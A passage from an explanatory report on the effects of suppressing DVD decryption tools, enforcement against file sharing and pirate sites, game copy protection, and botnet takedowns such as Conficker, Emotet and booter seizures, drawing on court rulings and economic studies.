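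California's courts reached a different result because DVD CCA had relied on trade secret law, which protects information only while it is secret. A trial judge ordered Andrew Bunner and other defendants to stop posting DeCSS, but refused to ban links to it because that would be too great a burden. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California held that such an order could be compatible with free speech if there was still a secret to protect, and sent the case back to determine whether there was. DVD CCA then dropped its suit, but the California Court of Appeal ruled anyway because the question was likely to come up again.

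The court said that posting a secret online does not automatically destroy it, since a posting may be obscure or short-lived. But people worldwide had been eagerly awaiting the code, and hundreds of sites had posted it before DVD CCA sued. An order against disclosure could not protect a secret that no longer existed. Kaplan could ignore this problem because the ban on circumvention tools protects the films whether or not the method is secret. DVD CCA took more than two months to sue, but a rights holder who relies on secrecy has to act within days.

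### Johansen's acquittals

Norwegian police searched Johansen's home in January 2000, and prosecutors charged him two years later under a law against breaking into protected data. The Oslo City Court acquitted him in January 2003. It found that he was entitled to view the contents of DVDs he had bought, and that prosecutors had not shown that he used DeCSS to make pirated copies. An appeals court retried the case and acquitted him that December, and prosecutors did not appeal further.

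Norway did not ban circumvention tools until 2005, so the person who wrote most of the program had committed no crime in his own country, even though the film industry had won a ruling against an American who republished it.

### Mirrors, songs and a prime number

After the ruling, *2600* removed its links but kept the addresses as plain text, as Openlaw's *DeCSS* noted. About four weeks later, Salon's *A bug in the legal code?* counted more than 200 addresses, which readers only had to paste into a browser. The industry's own court papers were nearly as useful, since they listed many of the sites that carried DeCSS, and a declaration by DVD CCA's president included source code for CSS.

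David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who had testified for Corley, wanted to show that nobody could draw a line between code and other speech. His *Gallery of CSS Descramblers* collected versions of the descrambling method in many forms, including a T-shirt and a haiku that described the whole procedure correctly. *Movie Industry Frowns on Professor's Software Gallery* (Gallagher, 2001) also describes a recording of someone singing the code to a guitar, a working version 434 bytes long, and a large prime number whose digits concealed the program.

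The studios' trade association demanded in February 2001 that the university take the site down. Touretzky asked which of the several dozen versions it objected to, and the association promised to respond "at the proper time". One of the association's lawyers said that a T-shirt was not a device and could not decrypt anything, but the lecture slide *Other DeCSS Issues* stated that the T-shirts and the gallery were both illegal under the *Corley* ruling.

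The gallery made the industry look foolish, but the law still affected what Touretzky was willing to post. He told Gallagher that using the code on his site took a fair amount of technical knowledge. He had heard of new software that let anyone copy a DVD easily, but said he would probably not post it, partly because he did not want to be sued.

### The products that companies could not sell

Companies with a business and assets to lose had more to fear from legal action than Touretzky did. In 2004 a federal court in California barred 321 Studios from selling its DVD-copying programs, and the company closed within months.

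RealNetworks, a media software company, tried to stay within the rules. It had a CSS licence, and its program RealDVD left the scrambling on each copied film, added a second layer of encryption and limited playback to five computers. The program went on sale on 30 September 2008, and a judge halted sales within days. In August 2009 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel extended the ban. She held that the owner of a DVD might well be entitled to make a backup, but that federal law still prohibited selling a tool to do it. RealNetworks settled in March 2010, paid $4.5 million towards the studios' legal costs and offered refunds to about 2,700 buyers.

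Kaleidescape's home servers, which sold for ten thousand dollars and more, stored a customer's DVDs and played them in any room. Kaleidescape too had a licence from DVD CCA, which sued it in 2004 for breach of contract. Kaleidescape won at trial in 2007, lost on appeal in 2009, and settled in 2014 after another judge ruled against it. It kept selling its servers for most of that decade, but few other companies would have wanted to enter a market where they could face years of litigation.

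VLC, a free media player from the French non-profit VideoLAN, includes a small library called libdvdcss that opens scrambled discs without a licensed key. Millions of people installed VLC, often without knowing that it did anything controversial. HandBrake, a free video converter, omits the library, so people who want to copy a scrambled DVD must find and add it themselves. Many versions of Linux also omit it. Adding it takes a few minutes if the user knows it exists.

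Ordinary users could easily play DVDs on unlicensed software, which cost the studios little as long as people bought the discs. The studios did fear copying, but that took an extra step that no major company was willing to remove.

### Keys that the industry could replace

CSS was almost impossible to repair because, as *Cryptography in Home Entertainment* points out, manufacturers had built it into millions of players and discs that the industry had little hope of recalling. Companies designed a new system, AACS, for the high-definition formats HD DVD and Blu-ray. Its 128-bit keys were far too long to guess, and its managers could replace keys that leaked. Each disc carried a block of data from which a player computed the key to the film. If attackers extracted a player's secrets, the managers could change the block on future discs so that those secrets no longer worked.

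In February 2007 a member of an online forum found a "processing key", a number that could decrypt every high-definition disc then on sale. The AACS managers demanded in April that websites remove it. When the news site Digg deleted posts containing the number on 1 May, its users reposted it so many times that Digg stopped deleting the posts that night. Within days the number was on hundreds of thousands of web pages.

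By then the managers had arranged to replace the key on discs due in shops on 22 May. About a week before that date, SlySoft, a company in Antigua, released a version of its copying program that opened the new discs. The old key still opened discs already sold. People who had bought a software player affected by the change had to update it before they could watch new films.

Replaceable keys did make copying software depend on continued maintenance. DeCSS worked on almost any DVD, but a program for high-definition discs needed a steady supply of new keys. This gave the industry a new point of control, because it could identify and target the maintainer. One maintainer, SlySoft, closed in February 2016, citing "regulatory requirements", but within weeks some of its developers were distributing the program again under another name.

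### What the suppression achieved

The attempt to stop determined users failed within weeks of DeCSS's release, and neither the New York ruling nor the 2007 key change reversed that. Secrecy had delayed these users longer than the lawsuits did. It protected CSS for about two and a half years after the first American discs went on sale, which was long enough for the studios to establish the format.

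The effect on ordinary users is harder to measure, because no study had a comparison group. Music CDs offer a rough comparison, since most were unencrypted and no ban applied to copying them. Apple's iTunes could copy a CD to a computer from its release in 2001, but it never did the same for a scrambled DVD. At first, some of the difference was technical. The studios' expert in the New York trial needed 20 to 45 minutes to decrypt *Sleepless in Seattle*, another 10 to 20 hours to match the sound to the compressed picture, and about six hours to swap it online for a copy of *The Matrix*. These obstacles had largely gone by 2008, but a court still took RealDVD off the market within days. The law therefore probably kept DVD copying out of mainstream products.

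It did much less to keep pirated films from ordinary users, because one person who decrypts a disc can supply everybody else. The studios could not point to a specific case of someone decrypting a film with DeCSS and sending it over the internet, but their investigator had downloaded between five and ten films that came from DVDs. The Los Angeles Times' *DVD Group Seeks Reversal of Ruling on Decoding Tool* reported that consumers would spend up to $15.4 billion on DVDs in 2003, while DVD CCA put the studios' annual losses to piracy at more than $3 billion. That loss figure is the industry's own and covers all piracy, so it doesn't show how much DeCSS contributed. The sales do show that the studios could do well even with their encryption broken, at least while downloads were slow.

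Suppressing DeCSS hurt lawful users. Linux users had no licensed player when DeCSS appeared, although two companies were planning one by the time of the trial. The Second Circuit Court of Appeals suggested that someone who wanted to quote from a film could point a camcorder at the screen, since the law did not guarantee a copy in the best format. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt groups of users, such as film teachers, from the ban on breaking a protection measure. The exemptions don't extend to the ban on tools, so a teacher may be allowed to decrypt a disc even though nobody in the United States may lawfully offer them a program designed to do it.

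## Enforcement against file sharing and unlicensed software

Since 1999 copyright owners have tried to shut down the networks that carry unlicensed copies of songs, films and programs. They won several large cases, but after each one users moved to systems with fewer parties to sue. Some enforcement measures still changed what people bought. Economists have measured these effects more carefully than anyone did for encryption or DVDs, because they could compare people or countries that enforcement affected strongly with others that it barely affected.

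### Napster, Grokster and BitTorrent

Napster, which opened in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers. Each user's program sent a list of its songs to Napster's servers, where anyone could search for a song and find which users had it. The songs never passed through Napster, but the company ran the only index, so it could see and block what people were sharing. A federal appeals court held in 2001 that Napster had to keep infringing songs out of the index. The service shut down that July.

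Napster's successors had no central index. On the networks that Grokster and StreamCast used, searches travelled between users' computers, so neither company knew what a particular user was copying or could stop it. The Supreme Court still ruled against them in 2005, because there was evidence that they had encouraged infringement. Justice Sonia Sotomayor lists that evidence in a separate opinion in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). The companies had advertised to users of earlier infringing services, declined to filter out infringing files, and relied on heavy use of their software for income. Grokster closed within months. StreamCast's program ran on an open network that other programs also used, so people could keep sharing files without StreamCast.

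BitTorrent was already in use by then. The programmer Bram Cohen wrote it to move large files efficiently and published it for anyone to use. A download works like this:

1. The person sharing a file divides it into pieces and calculates a short fingerprint of each piece. A small "torrent" file lists the fingerprints and the address of a tracker, a server that keeps a list of who is sharing the file.
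2. That person posts the torrent on an index site, where others can search for it.
3. A downloader's program reads the torrent and asks the tracker who else has the file.
4. The program requests different pieces from different people. It checks each piece against its fingerprint and discards any that do not match, so it can safely accept pieces from strangers.
5. Once the program has a complete piece, it starts sending that piece to other downloaders.

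Popular files become easier to get over BitTorrent because everyone who downloads a file also supplies it to others. Later versions of BitTorrent can work without a tracker, the server that lists who has each file, because users' computers keep that list jointly. A magnet link, which is a line of text containing one fingerprint, can replace the torrent file. Linux developers distribute their systems over BitTorrent, and Mistral AI used it to release Mixtral.

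This design has no company at its centre, so copyright owners had to pursue the index sites and the users. A Swedish court convicted the people behind The Pirate Bay, the best-known index, in 2009, but the site stayed online. Users are easy to trace because anyone who joins a download can see the internet addresses of the others.

Action against users had some effect, according to the evidence reviewed in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020). A French law that threatened repeat offenders with penalties raised digital music sales by about 25%. A Swedish law that made it easier to take pirates to court raised music sales by 36% for six months, but sales returned to normal when enforcement weakened. Well-publicised threats of lawsuits in the music industry made people share less, although most of the files remained available. A study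 of similar laws in six countries found no gain at the box office. Such measures are also expensive and unpopular, and governments have largely lost interest in them.

### What a takedown notice requires

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the studios used against DeCSS, also gives companies that store other people's files a "safe harbour" from liability for their users' uploads if they follow a procedure. The copyright owner sends the host a notice identifying the work and the location of the copy. The host must promptly remove the copy and tell the person who posted it. If that person disputes the claim in a counter-notice, the host should restore the material after 10 to 14 working days unless the owner sues. The host also needs a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

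A takedown notice covers only the copies it lists. If somebody uploads the same file again, the owner has to find it and send another notice, as Anthropic discovered in 2026 with copies of its agent code. A notice to a torrent index can get a link removed, but the file stays on users' computers.

MarkMonitor, which tracks infringement for record companies, sent 163,148 notices to one American internet provider, Cox Communications, over about two years. Sotomayor writes that Cox receives thousands of notices a day. MarkMonitor's notices identified customers whose connections people were using to share music. Cox didn't host the files, so it had nothing to take down.

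Takedowns can work when they remove the files and make other copies harder to find. Danaher and colleagues cite a study in which sales of e-books rose by 15% after a company got pirated copies of them removed from websites and search results. They also cite an experiment in which people turned more to legal copies of films when pirate links appeared lower in their search results. These findings support GitHub's argument to NTIA that material on the internet reaches few people unless platforms help them find it.

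### Closing Megaupload

Megaupload was a cyberlocker, a site that stored files for its users and gave them links to share. It held 25 million gigabytes of data and at one point accounted for 4% of the world's internet traffic. American prosecutors alleged that it paid people who uploaded popular files. Because the files were on Megaupload's own servers, the US Justice Department could shut down the whole service, which nobody could do to BitTorrent. It did so on 19 January 2012 and seized the servers, and within three days none of the files were available.

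Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, measured how online film sales changed in 12 countries after the shutdown of Megaupload and its sister site. In December 2011, nearly 17% of internet users in Spain visited one of the sites, compared with fewer than 2% in the United States. If the shutdown turned pirates into customers, sales should have risen more in countries where the sites had been more popular, such as Spain.

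After Megaupload was shut down, digital sales rose more in countries where a larger share of internet users had visited its sites. For each extra percentage point of users who had visited, weekly sales were about 2.5% to 3.3% higher than they would otherwise have been. Across all 12 countries, digital revenue from sales and rentals was 6.5% to 8.5% higher over the next 18 weeks. Danaher and Smith repeated the calculation for the following winter, when there was no shutdown, and found no similar rise, so the usual pattern of sales after Christmas does not explain the result.

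The gain in revenue was small. The three studios that supplied the data sold between 14,800 and 19,000 more films a week and rented out between 38,700 and 47,400 more, worth about $400,000 to $500,000 a week at the study's average prices. Most people who lost access to Megaupload evidently did not start paying for films online. Much of the evidence on sales comes from only four countries (France, Spain, Belgium and Mexico). The case was also so well publicised that other cyberlockers changed their policies, which may have added to the effect.

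The shutdown of Megaupload also cut off users from lawful files they had stored there. Prosecutors said that 90% of the site's 66.6 million registered users had never stored anything on it, which leaves more than six million who had. The shutdown may also have hurt some film-makers, as a later study found that it raised box-office takings for big films but lowered them for small ones.

### Blocking one site and blocking many

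Governments can rarely seize a site's servers abroad, but they can order internet providers at home to block the site. Typically the provider stops translating the site's name into the numerical address a browser needs. The site keeps running, so users can still reach it through a mirror or a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. They can also look for the same files elsewhere.

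Danaher and colleagues compared three waves of website blocks ordered by British courts. The first, in May 2012, covered only The Pirate Bay, which reportedly had 3.7 million British users. Courts added 19 video sites in November 2013 and another 53 a year later. The orders applied to six internet providers with 98% of the market.

A market research company supplied records of the websites that volunteers had visited, covering 24,620 people for 2014. For the earlier waves, because of privacy rules, the company would release only averages for ten groups, sorted by how often their members had used the sites that were about to be blocked. Everyone faced the same block, but it mattered most to people who had used those sites heavily, so Danaher and colleagues tested whether heavy users changed their habits more than light users and non-users did.

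| Sites blocked | Visits to blocked sites | Visits to other pirate sites | Visits to VPN sites | Visits to paid streaming sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (2012) | Down 80–95% | Torrent sites up | Up | No lasting change |
| 19 (2013) | Down 80–90% | Cyberlockers down, no clear fall for torrent sites | Up | Up |
| 53 (2014) | Down 88% | Down | No clear change | Up |

In 2013 and 2014, people affected by the blocks used paid streaming sites 7% to 12% more than they otherwise would have. Danaher and colleagues think this happened because replacing the blocked sites took effort. Someone who loses one pirate site probably knows another, but after losing dozens they have to search for a new one, learn how to use it and risk downloading malware, so Netflix may seem easier. Blocking many sites at once may also have convinced people that the authorities were serious.

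The heaviest users of pirate sites cut back but did not stop. In 2014, 122 people in the sample had been making at least 50 visits a month to the sites that were about to be blocked. Their visits to all pirate sites then fell from about 264 a month to 78, while their visits to paid sites rose from one to about three. Part of the fall in pirate visits would have happened anyway, since people selected for unusually heavy use in one period tend to use less in the next.

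Advanced Television's *Study* (2020) notes that the data covered only three months after each wave of blocking, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* describes a less favourable academic study, in which blocks reduced internet traffic but did not clearly increase the use of paid video services.

### Denuvo and the first twelve weeks

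Many game publishers try to protect the program itself with Denuvo, a commercial system that adds checks to a game so that unauthorised copies do not run. Crackers remove or bypass these checks, which has taken days for some games and months for others. Once one cracker succeeds, anyone can download the cracked copy.

The economist William Volckmann used this variation to estimate what a crack costs. According to heise online's *Games*, his study covered 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Neither a game's price nor its user ratings predicted how soon crackers would break its protection. Volckmann therefore treated the timing as random, which let him compare games that lost their protection early with similar games that still had it.

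A game cracked very soon after release lost about 20% of its revenue, according to TweakTown. The loss shrank with each further week of protection, and by the twelfth week a crack made practically no difference because so little revenue was left to lose.

A game earns most of its money soon after release, so 12 weeks of protection is worth nearly as much to the publisher as permanent protection would be. Denuvo therefore succeeded whenever it delayed a crack long enough, even though determined users could eventually get a free copy of every cracked game. A delay is this valuable only for products that lose their value quickly. Film studios expected to sell their old films on DVD for many years, so a 12-week delay would have done little for them.

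Volckmann also concludes that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo in a game for more than three months. It can cause technical problems for paying customers, and many of them dislike it. Removing it after the launch period would spare them these problems at almost no cost.

### Cheap legal services and subscriptions

Some gains credited to enforcement may instead be due to better legal services. Danaher and Smith report that worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by half in the ten years after Napster appeared, though they add that the fall alone does not prove piracy caused it. Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) reports that the American industry is now worth $17.7 billion. Yet illegal copies never went away, and the Supreme Court observed in 2026 that anyone with an internet connection and easily obtained software can still share music unlawfully.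 But people can now stream almost any song legally, either for a monthly fee or free with advertisements.

The British blocking study's estimates imply that visits to paid streaming sites rose by about 14% between autumn 2014 and the following winter among people who had not used the blocked sites. The blocks cannot explain that rise, though the time of year might account for part of it. Among people who had used the sites, the blocks added another 7% to 12%. So the blocks increased paid streaming, but on this rough comparison, by no more than it was growing without them.

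Legal services also make it harder to compare blocking one site with blocking many. Netflix opened in Britain in January 2012, four months before providers blocked The Pirate Bay. Some users may have stayed with piracy because they did not yet know of a good paid service, rather than because the courts had blocked too few sites. The rise in visits to other torrent sites still suggests that replacements were easy to find in 2012. But the number of blocked sites and the quality of the legal alternatives increased together, and three waves of blocks are too few to separate their effects.

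Software companies have moved from one-off sales to subscriptions. Adobe, for instance, stopped developing new versions of Photoshop for one-off purchase in 2013. A subscription program regularly checks over the internet that the customer has paid. Crackers can remove the check from a copy on their own computer, but that copy gets no official updates and cannot use features that run on the company's servers. A product comes closer to hosted access as more of it runs on those servers.

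Subscriptions also replace a bill of several hundred dollars with a small monthly one. If piracy then falls, some people have probably started paying because the program became affordable and others because the pirated copy became worse. The companies gain either way, but only the second effect comes from controlling the software.

Enforcement probably helped the legal services by keeping their free rivals small and inconvenient. No well-known company could offer Napster's original service after 2001, and the people who ran its successors always risked a lawsuit. But music sales recovered while illegal copies were still easy to find, which suggests that convenience and price helped more than enforcement did.

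### Cox v. Sony and the new site-blocking bills

Lawsuits against individual users achieved little, so the record companies turned to internet providers. Everyone who shares files needs a provider, and providers know which customer is behind each internet address. Sony and other music companies sued Cox, which has about six million subscribers, for continuing to serve customers after repeated notices of infringement.

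Cox sent warnings, then suspended service, and considered cutting a customer off permanently after 13 notices. Sony pointed out that Cox had terminated only 32 customers for infringement in about two years, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement reported to it. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. An appeals court threw out that sum but agreed that Cox was liable for supplying a service to people it knew would use it to infringe.

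The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 25 March 2026. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and seven of them joined an opinion that sets a narrow test. A company is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intended them to infringe, and knowing that some of them do is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement, as Grokster did, or that its service has no substantial lawful use.

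Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the test too narrow. She warned that a provider could now knowingly sell a connection to someone whom another provider had cut off for years of piracy. She also argued that the ruling makes the safe harbour obsolete, since providers no longer face the liability it protected them from. Companies that host files may be more cautious. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, expects most service providers to keep following the takedown rules as extra protection.

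The decision removed a control point that could have harmed many innocent people. One IP address often serves a whole household, coffee shop or student dormitory, and the provider cannot tell which user shared a file.

The Supreme Court's decision also made proposals for site blocking more urgent, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Eyes Unified Pirate Site-Blocking Bill After Supreme Court Copyright Decision* (2026). Several dozen countries already block pirate sites. The United States has no general site-blocking law, and Congress avoided the subject for more than a decade after shelving the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in 2012. Even so, American courts have often granted blocking orders, as the digital-rights group EFF notes.

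Members of Congress introduced two rival bills in September 2026 that would let copyright owners ask a court to order American internet providers to block foreign pirate sites. Both also cover the large services that translate site names into addresses. The bills differ over VPNs (Van der Sar, *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability*). Representative Darrell Issa's bill covers VPN companies with more than 100,000 American users, while the DEFEND IP Act, which has sponsors from both parties in both chambers, leaves VPNs out. EFF's Mullin (2026), in *Congress Has Another Site-Blocking Bill, And This One Targets VPNs*, objects that site blocking would undermine basic internet infrastructure.

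The British results suggest that a law could affect most users without restricting VPNs. Visits to the 53 sites blocked in 2014 fell by 88% even though VPNs remained available throughout. The records came from software on the volunteers' own computers, so that figure includes visits made through a VPN.

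## Botnet takedowns

A botnet is a network of infected computers that an operator controls through servers. The operator may use it to send spam, steal passwords or flood websites with traffic, or may rent it to other criminals. The malware on each computer needs a server to send it instructions and receive the data it steals. Police or security companies can therefore disable millions of copies by cutting that connection, without finding or deleting any of them. This makes a botnet easier to disable than a pirated film, which keeps playing after the site that supplied it has closed.

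There have been many botnet takedowns since 2008. They usually work at once, but most of the operators described below were active again within a year, some within weeks.

### How a takedown works

Most operations follow roughly the same steps:

1. Researchers collect samples of the malware and extract the addresses of its control servers. The security company ESET does this automatically. In an article on the Japanese site ASCII.jp (2026), ESET describes how it shared its findings on two malware kits, Amadey and StealC, for an operation that disabled about 50 domain names and 200 servers.
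2. Investigators work out who controls each address. A hosting company runs the server. A registrar sells the domain name, the readable address that leads to the server, and a registry keeps the master list of names with a particular ending, such as .com.
3. Police obtain warrants or court orders that require these companies to hand over the servers and names. Microsoft has obtained similar orders by suing the operators.
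4. Everyone tries to act on the same day, because an operator who still controls one server can use it to send infected computers a new set of addresses.
5. Investigators point the seized names at a server of their own, called a sinkhole. Infected computers contact the sinkhole, which gives them no orders but records their internet addresses, so that internet providers can warn the owners.
6. Sometimes police also send a command through the botnet that removes the malware. This alters the computers of people who never agreed to it, so it needs clear legal authority.

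A sinkhole works only while defenders keep control of the domain names. French police disrupted the Retadup worm in 2019. About five years later, somebody began re-registering its old control domains and used them to send new malware to computers that were still infected, according to The Hacker News' *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (2026). The security company Kaspersky says it has protected about 15,000 computers from the revived worm.

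Some botnets have no central server. Their infected computers pass orders to one another, much as BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file. This makes them harder but not impossible to take down. American authorities led an operation on 31 August 2026 that redirected the traffic of one such botnet, Sality, after a years-long effort. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that Sality gave its operator access to up to a million computers at its peak. Unlike BitTorrent users, who want to keep sharing, the owners of infected computers gain nothing from helping the botnet survive.

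### Conficker's 50,000 addresses a day

The Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008 through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier. Many people, especially users of pirated copies of Windows, had not installed the fix, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned.

Earlier botnets contacted a few dozen fixed domain names, which defenders learned to block. Each computer infected with the Conficker worm instead used a formula to produce a new list of 250 names every day, and tried them every three hours. The worm's author could run the same formula, register any name on a future list and leave instructions there, so seizing the names on an old list achieved nothing.

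Researchers soon worked out the worm's formula for generating domain names, so they could register the names before the author did. But they had to block every name on the list, because the author needed only one. By early 2009 two versions of the worm were circulating, and Microsoft's *The story of Conficker* (2009) estimated that registering 500 names a day would cost thousands of dollars daily for the foreseeable future. The author then released a version, usually called Conficker C, that would generate 50,000 names a day from 1 April 2009.

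Suppose each domain name costs $10. Blocking 250 names costs the defenders $2,500 a day and blocking 50,000 costs $500,000, but the malware's author still pays $10 for one name.

That comparison slightly exaggerates the author's advantage. Each computer with Conficker C tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 names, so if it chose them at random, a single name would have reached about 1% of the infected computers that day. To reach half of them in a day, the author would have needed about 69 names, which would have cost $690, and the defenders would still have paid more than 700 times as much.

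Microsoft and other companies formed the Conficker Working Group with academic researchers and the organisations that run the domain name system, and the group paid almost nothing for the names. Three companies ran the registries for .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz, which covered all the names that the original version of the worm could produce. ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide, waived its fees, and most registrars charged nothing. Chinese authorities agreed to block the names ending in .cn. The registries could refuse a name as easily as sell it, so working through them was a much better way to control the names than buying them on the market.

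Conficker C used domain names from about 110 registries, most of them belonging to individual countries. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) describes how ICANN staff contacted all of them before the April deadline. A few replied that their national laws barred them from helping, but the vast majority cooperated.

The group is known to have missed two names, one on 10 March and another on 17 March, and the author used the gaps to update more computers. Nearly a million machines moved to Conficker C in all. On 1 April the group blocked all the names and the author did nothing. A week later the author installed a spam program and fake antivirus software through another feature of Conficker C, which let infected computers update one another directly. Some members of the group came to believe the 50,000 names had been a decoy to keep them busy.

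The Rendon Group found no sign that the author used the botnet again. Nearly everyone it interviewed thought the Conficker Working Group had succeeded in keeping the author from controlling the botnet. They were probably right about the older versions, which could not easily update without a domain name. Success is less certain for Conficker C, because the author could still reach those computers directly and may have stopped for fear of arrest. Microsoft had offered a $250,000 reward, but nobody had publicly identified the author by the time of the study.

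The group could not clean the infected computers. Owning the domain names did not let it send a removal command, because the worm's author had used encryption to stop anyone else from giving the machines orders. A year after the outbreak, between five and thirteen million computers still had one of the older versions. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-mortem of a Zombie*, found nearly a million machines still infected six years after the group had set up its sinkholes. Several countries had run national malware-removal programmes, but The Register (2015) quotes the researchers as disappointed to find no evidence that these had sped up the clean-up. Somebody had to keep blocking the domain names for as long as the machines were infected.

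The blocking did little harm to lawful users. Conficker's formula sometimes produced domain names that already belonged to somebody. Infected computers were due to contact one owned by Southwest Airlines on 13 March. Their traffic could have slowed or shut down the airline's website, so the airline redirected the name to a sinkhole. The group shut down a few legitimate websites by mistake but restored them quickly. No regulator supervised these decisions, and a less careful group could have done more harm.

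### How quickly botnets came back

Few takedowns since then have kept a botnet's operator out for as long. The table shows the first clear sign of recovery in six other cases.

| Target | Takedown | Main action | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Botnets hosted by McColo | November 2008 | Internet providers cut off the hosting company | Spam at its old level by April 2009 |
| Emotet | January 2021 | Police seized servers and removed the malware | Spreading again in November 2021 |
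| Qakbot | August 2023 | FBI took over the traffic and removed the malware | New campaign in December 2023 |
| Lumma Stealer | May 2025 | Police and companies seized or blocked about 2,300 names | Attacks at their usual level by July 2025 |
| DanaBot | May 2025 | Police dismantled the control servers | Active again by November 2025 |
| StealC | June 2026 | Police and companies seized servers and names | Rebuilt by autumn 2026 |

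McColo was a Californian company that rented out servers. The botnets it hosted sent more than 75% of the world's spam, according to *Spam levels recover* (Helen Martin, 2009). The companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off after seeing evidence of what was on its network. Spam fell by a reported two thirds but began rising again within two weeks. The security company FireEye had been registering the backup domain names of Srizbi, one of the largest botnets, to keep its operators out. After about two weeks FireEye could no longer afford to, and the operators regained control.

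Even the initial fall in spam after McColo's shutdown may have mattered less than it seemed. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, asked whether the missing messages had been hard to block or whether filters would have caught them anyway, in which case few people would have noticed the difference. He confirmed the fall at a British internet provider and found that it disproportionately affected some of the rough methods used to detect spam.

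Police went further against Emotet, which criminals used to get other malware onto company networks. After seizing its servers, German police sent infected computers an update that deleted the malware in April 2021. The operators returned that November by buying or borrowing access to computers in another botnet, TrickBot. The FBI likewise sent a removal program to computers infected with Qakbot, which it had found on more than 700,000 machines. Less than four months later, Qakbot's operators were sending out new versions. Removal protects the computers that police can reach, but the operators keep their source code and contacts and can infect other machines.

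Lumma Stealer steals passwords and files, and its developers rent it to other criminals. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* found that Lumma targeted only slightly fewer accounts belonging to the company's customers in May 2025. Lumma's main developer said police could not seize the main server because it was outside their jurisdiction, so they broke into it and wiped its disks, including the backups, twice. The developers restored access and moved many of their domains from the American company Cloudflare to providers in Russia. In February 2026 researchers at Bitdefender described Lumma as "back at scale", according to *Once-hobbled Lumma Stealer is back with lures that are hard to resist* (2026).

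The largest current campaign is Operation Endgame, which European and North American police began in 2024 with help from private companies. It targets the tools that ransomware gangs use to get into networks. DanaBot, a target of its May 2025 phase, returned after six months. Its new control servers used Tor, a network that hides a server's location, according to ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025).

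In June 2026, police and companies acted against 326 servers and 142 domain names belonging to StealC, Amadey and another kit called SocGholish. They also restricted the use of cryptocurrency worth more than €41 million, according to Albanian Daily News' *Global Cyber Strike Disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC Malware Networks* (2026). By late October, StealC had returned under a new name, according to Ahmed's *StealC Malware Returns as Stadia RAT After Operation Endgame Takedown* (2026).

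Police attacked StealC again in November 2026, together with Gootloader and CastleRAT. They seized 235 servers and 257 domain names in all, and cleaned 681 websites that criminals had hacked to spread Gootloader. The US Justice Department estimated that Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers and caused losses of about $28.8 million since 2018 (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). It is too early to know how long this takedown will last.

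A temporary takedown can still be worthwhile, because each week a botnet is down prevents roughly a week's worth of spam or theft. Defenders can also use the time. Microsoft initially aimed to slow Conficker's spread while people installed the fix. In November 2026, police gave the stolen passwords they had found to services that let people check whether theirs were among them.

### A study of attacks for hire

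Counts of new infections or seized servers show that a takedown happened, but they are weak evidence of how much crime it prevented. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on one type of crime by counting attacks before and after police seized the websites that sold them.

Booters are websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which send so much traffic to a website or home connection that it stops working. Some booters use botnets, while others send small requests to badly configured computers and forge the victim's address as the sender, so that much larger replies go to the victim. A subscription costs a few dollars a month and takes little skill to use. Customers include teenagers who want to disrupt a school exam or knock an opponent out of an online game.

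On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. It seized another 13 names, belonging to 11 booters, on 5 May 2023. The British police also set up fake booters, which invited people to register and then warned them that they were breaking the law.

Vu and colleagues worked with the police and recorded visits to the seized domain names. To count attacks, they used four datasets covering the two years to June 2023. Two came from networks of decoy computers that imitate the badly configured machines. The third came from NETSCOUT, a company that protects networks against attacks, and the fourth from the booters themselves, most of which advertise how many attacks they have carried out. They then used a regression model to estimate how far the weekly number of attacks fell below the number predicted from the earlier trend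 and the time of year.

| Data | Attacks a week before December 2022 seizures | Attacks a week afterwards | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | Down 39% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | Down 43% |
| NETSCOUT (attacks of the type most booters use) | 100,000 | 70,000 | Down 16% |
| Booters' own figures | 55 million | 45 million | Down 13% |

The last column converts the coefficients of Vu and colleagues' model into percentages. All four estimates are statistically significant, but the fall in attacks lasted six weeks at most. The seizures of May 2023 had no clear effect in any of the four datasets. The December figures may overstate the effect because attacks often decline around Christmas, and Vu and colleagues treat the estimate as an upper limit. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) also measured only a temporary reduction in an earlier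 study, *DDoS Hide & Seek*, after the FBI seized 15 booters in December 2018.

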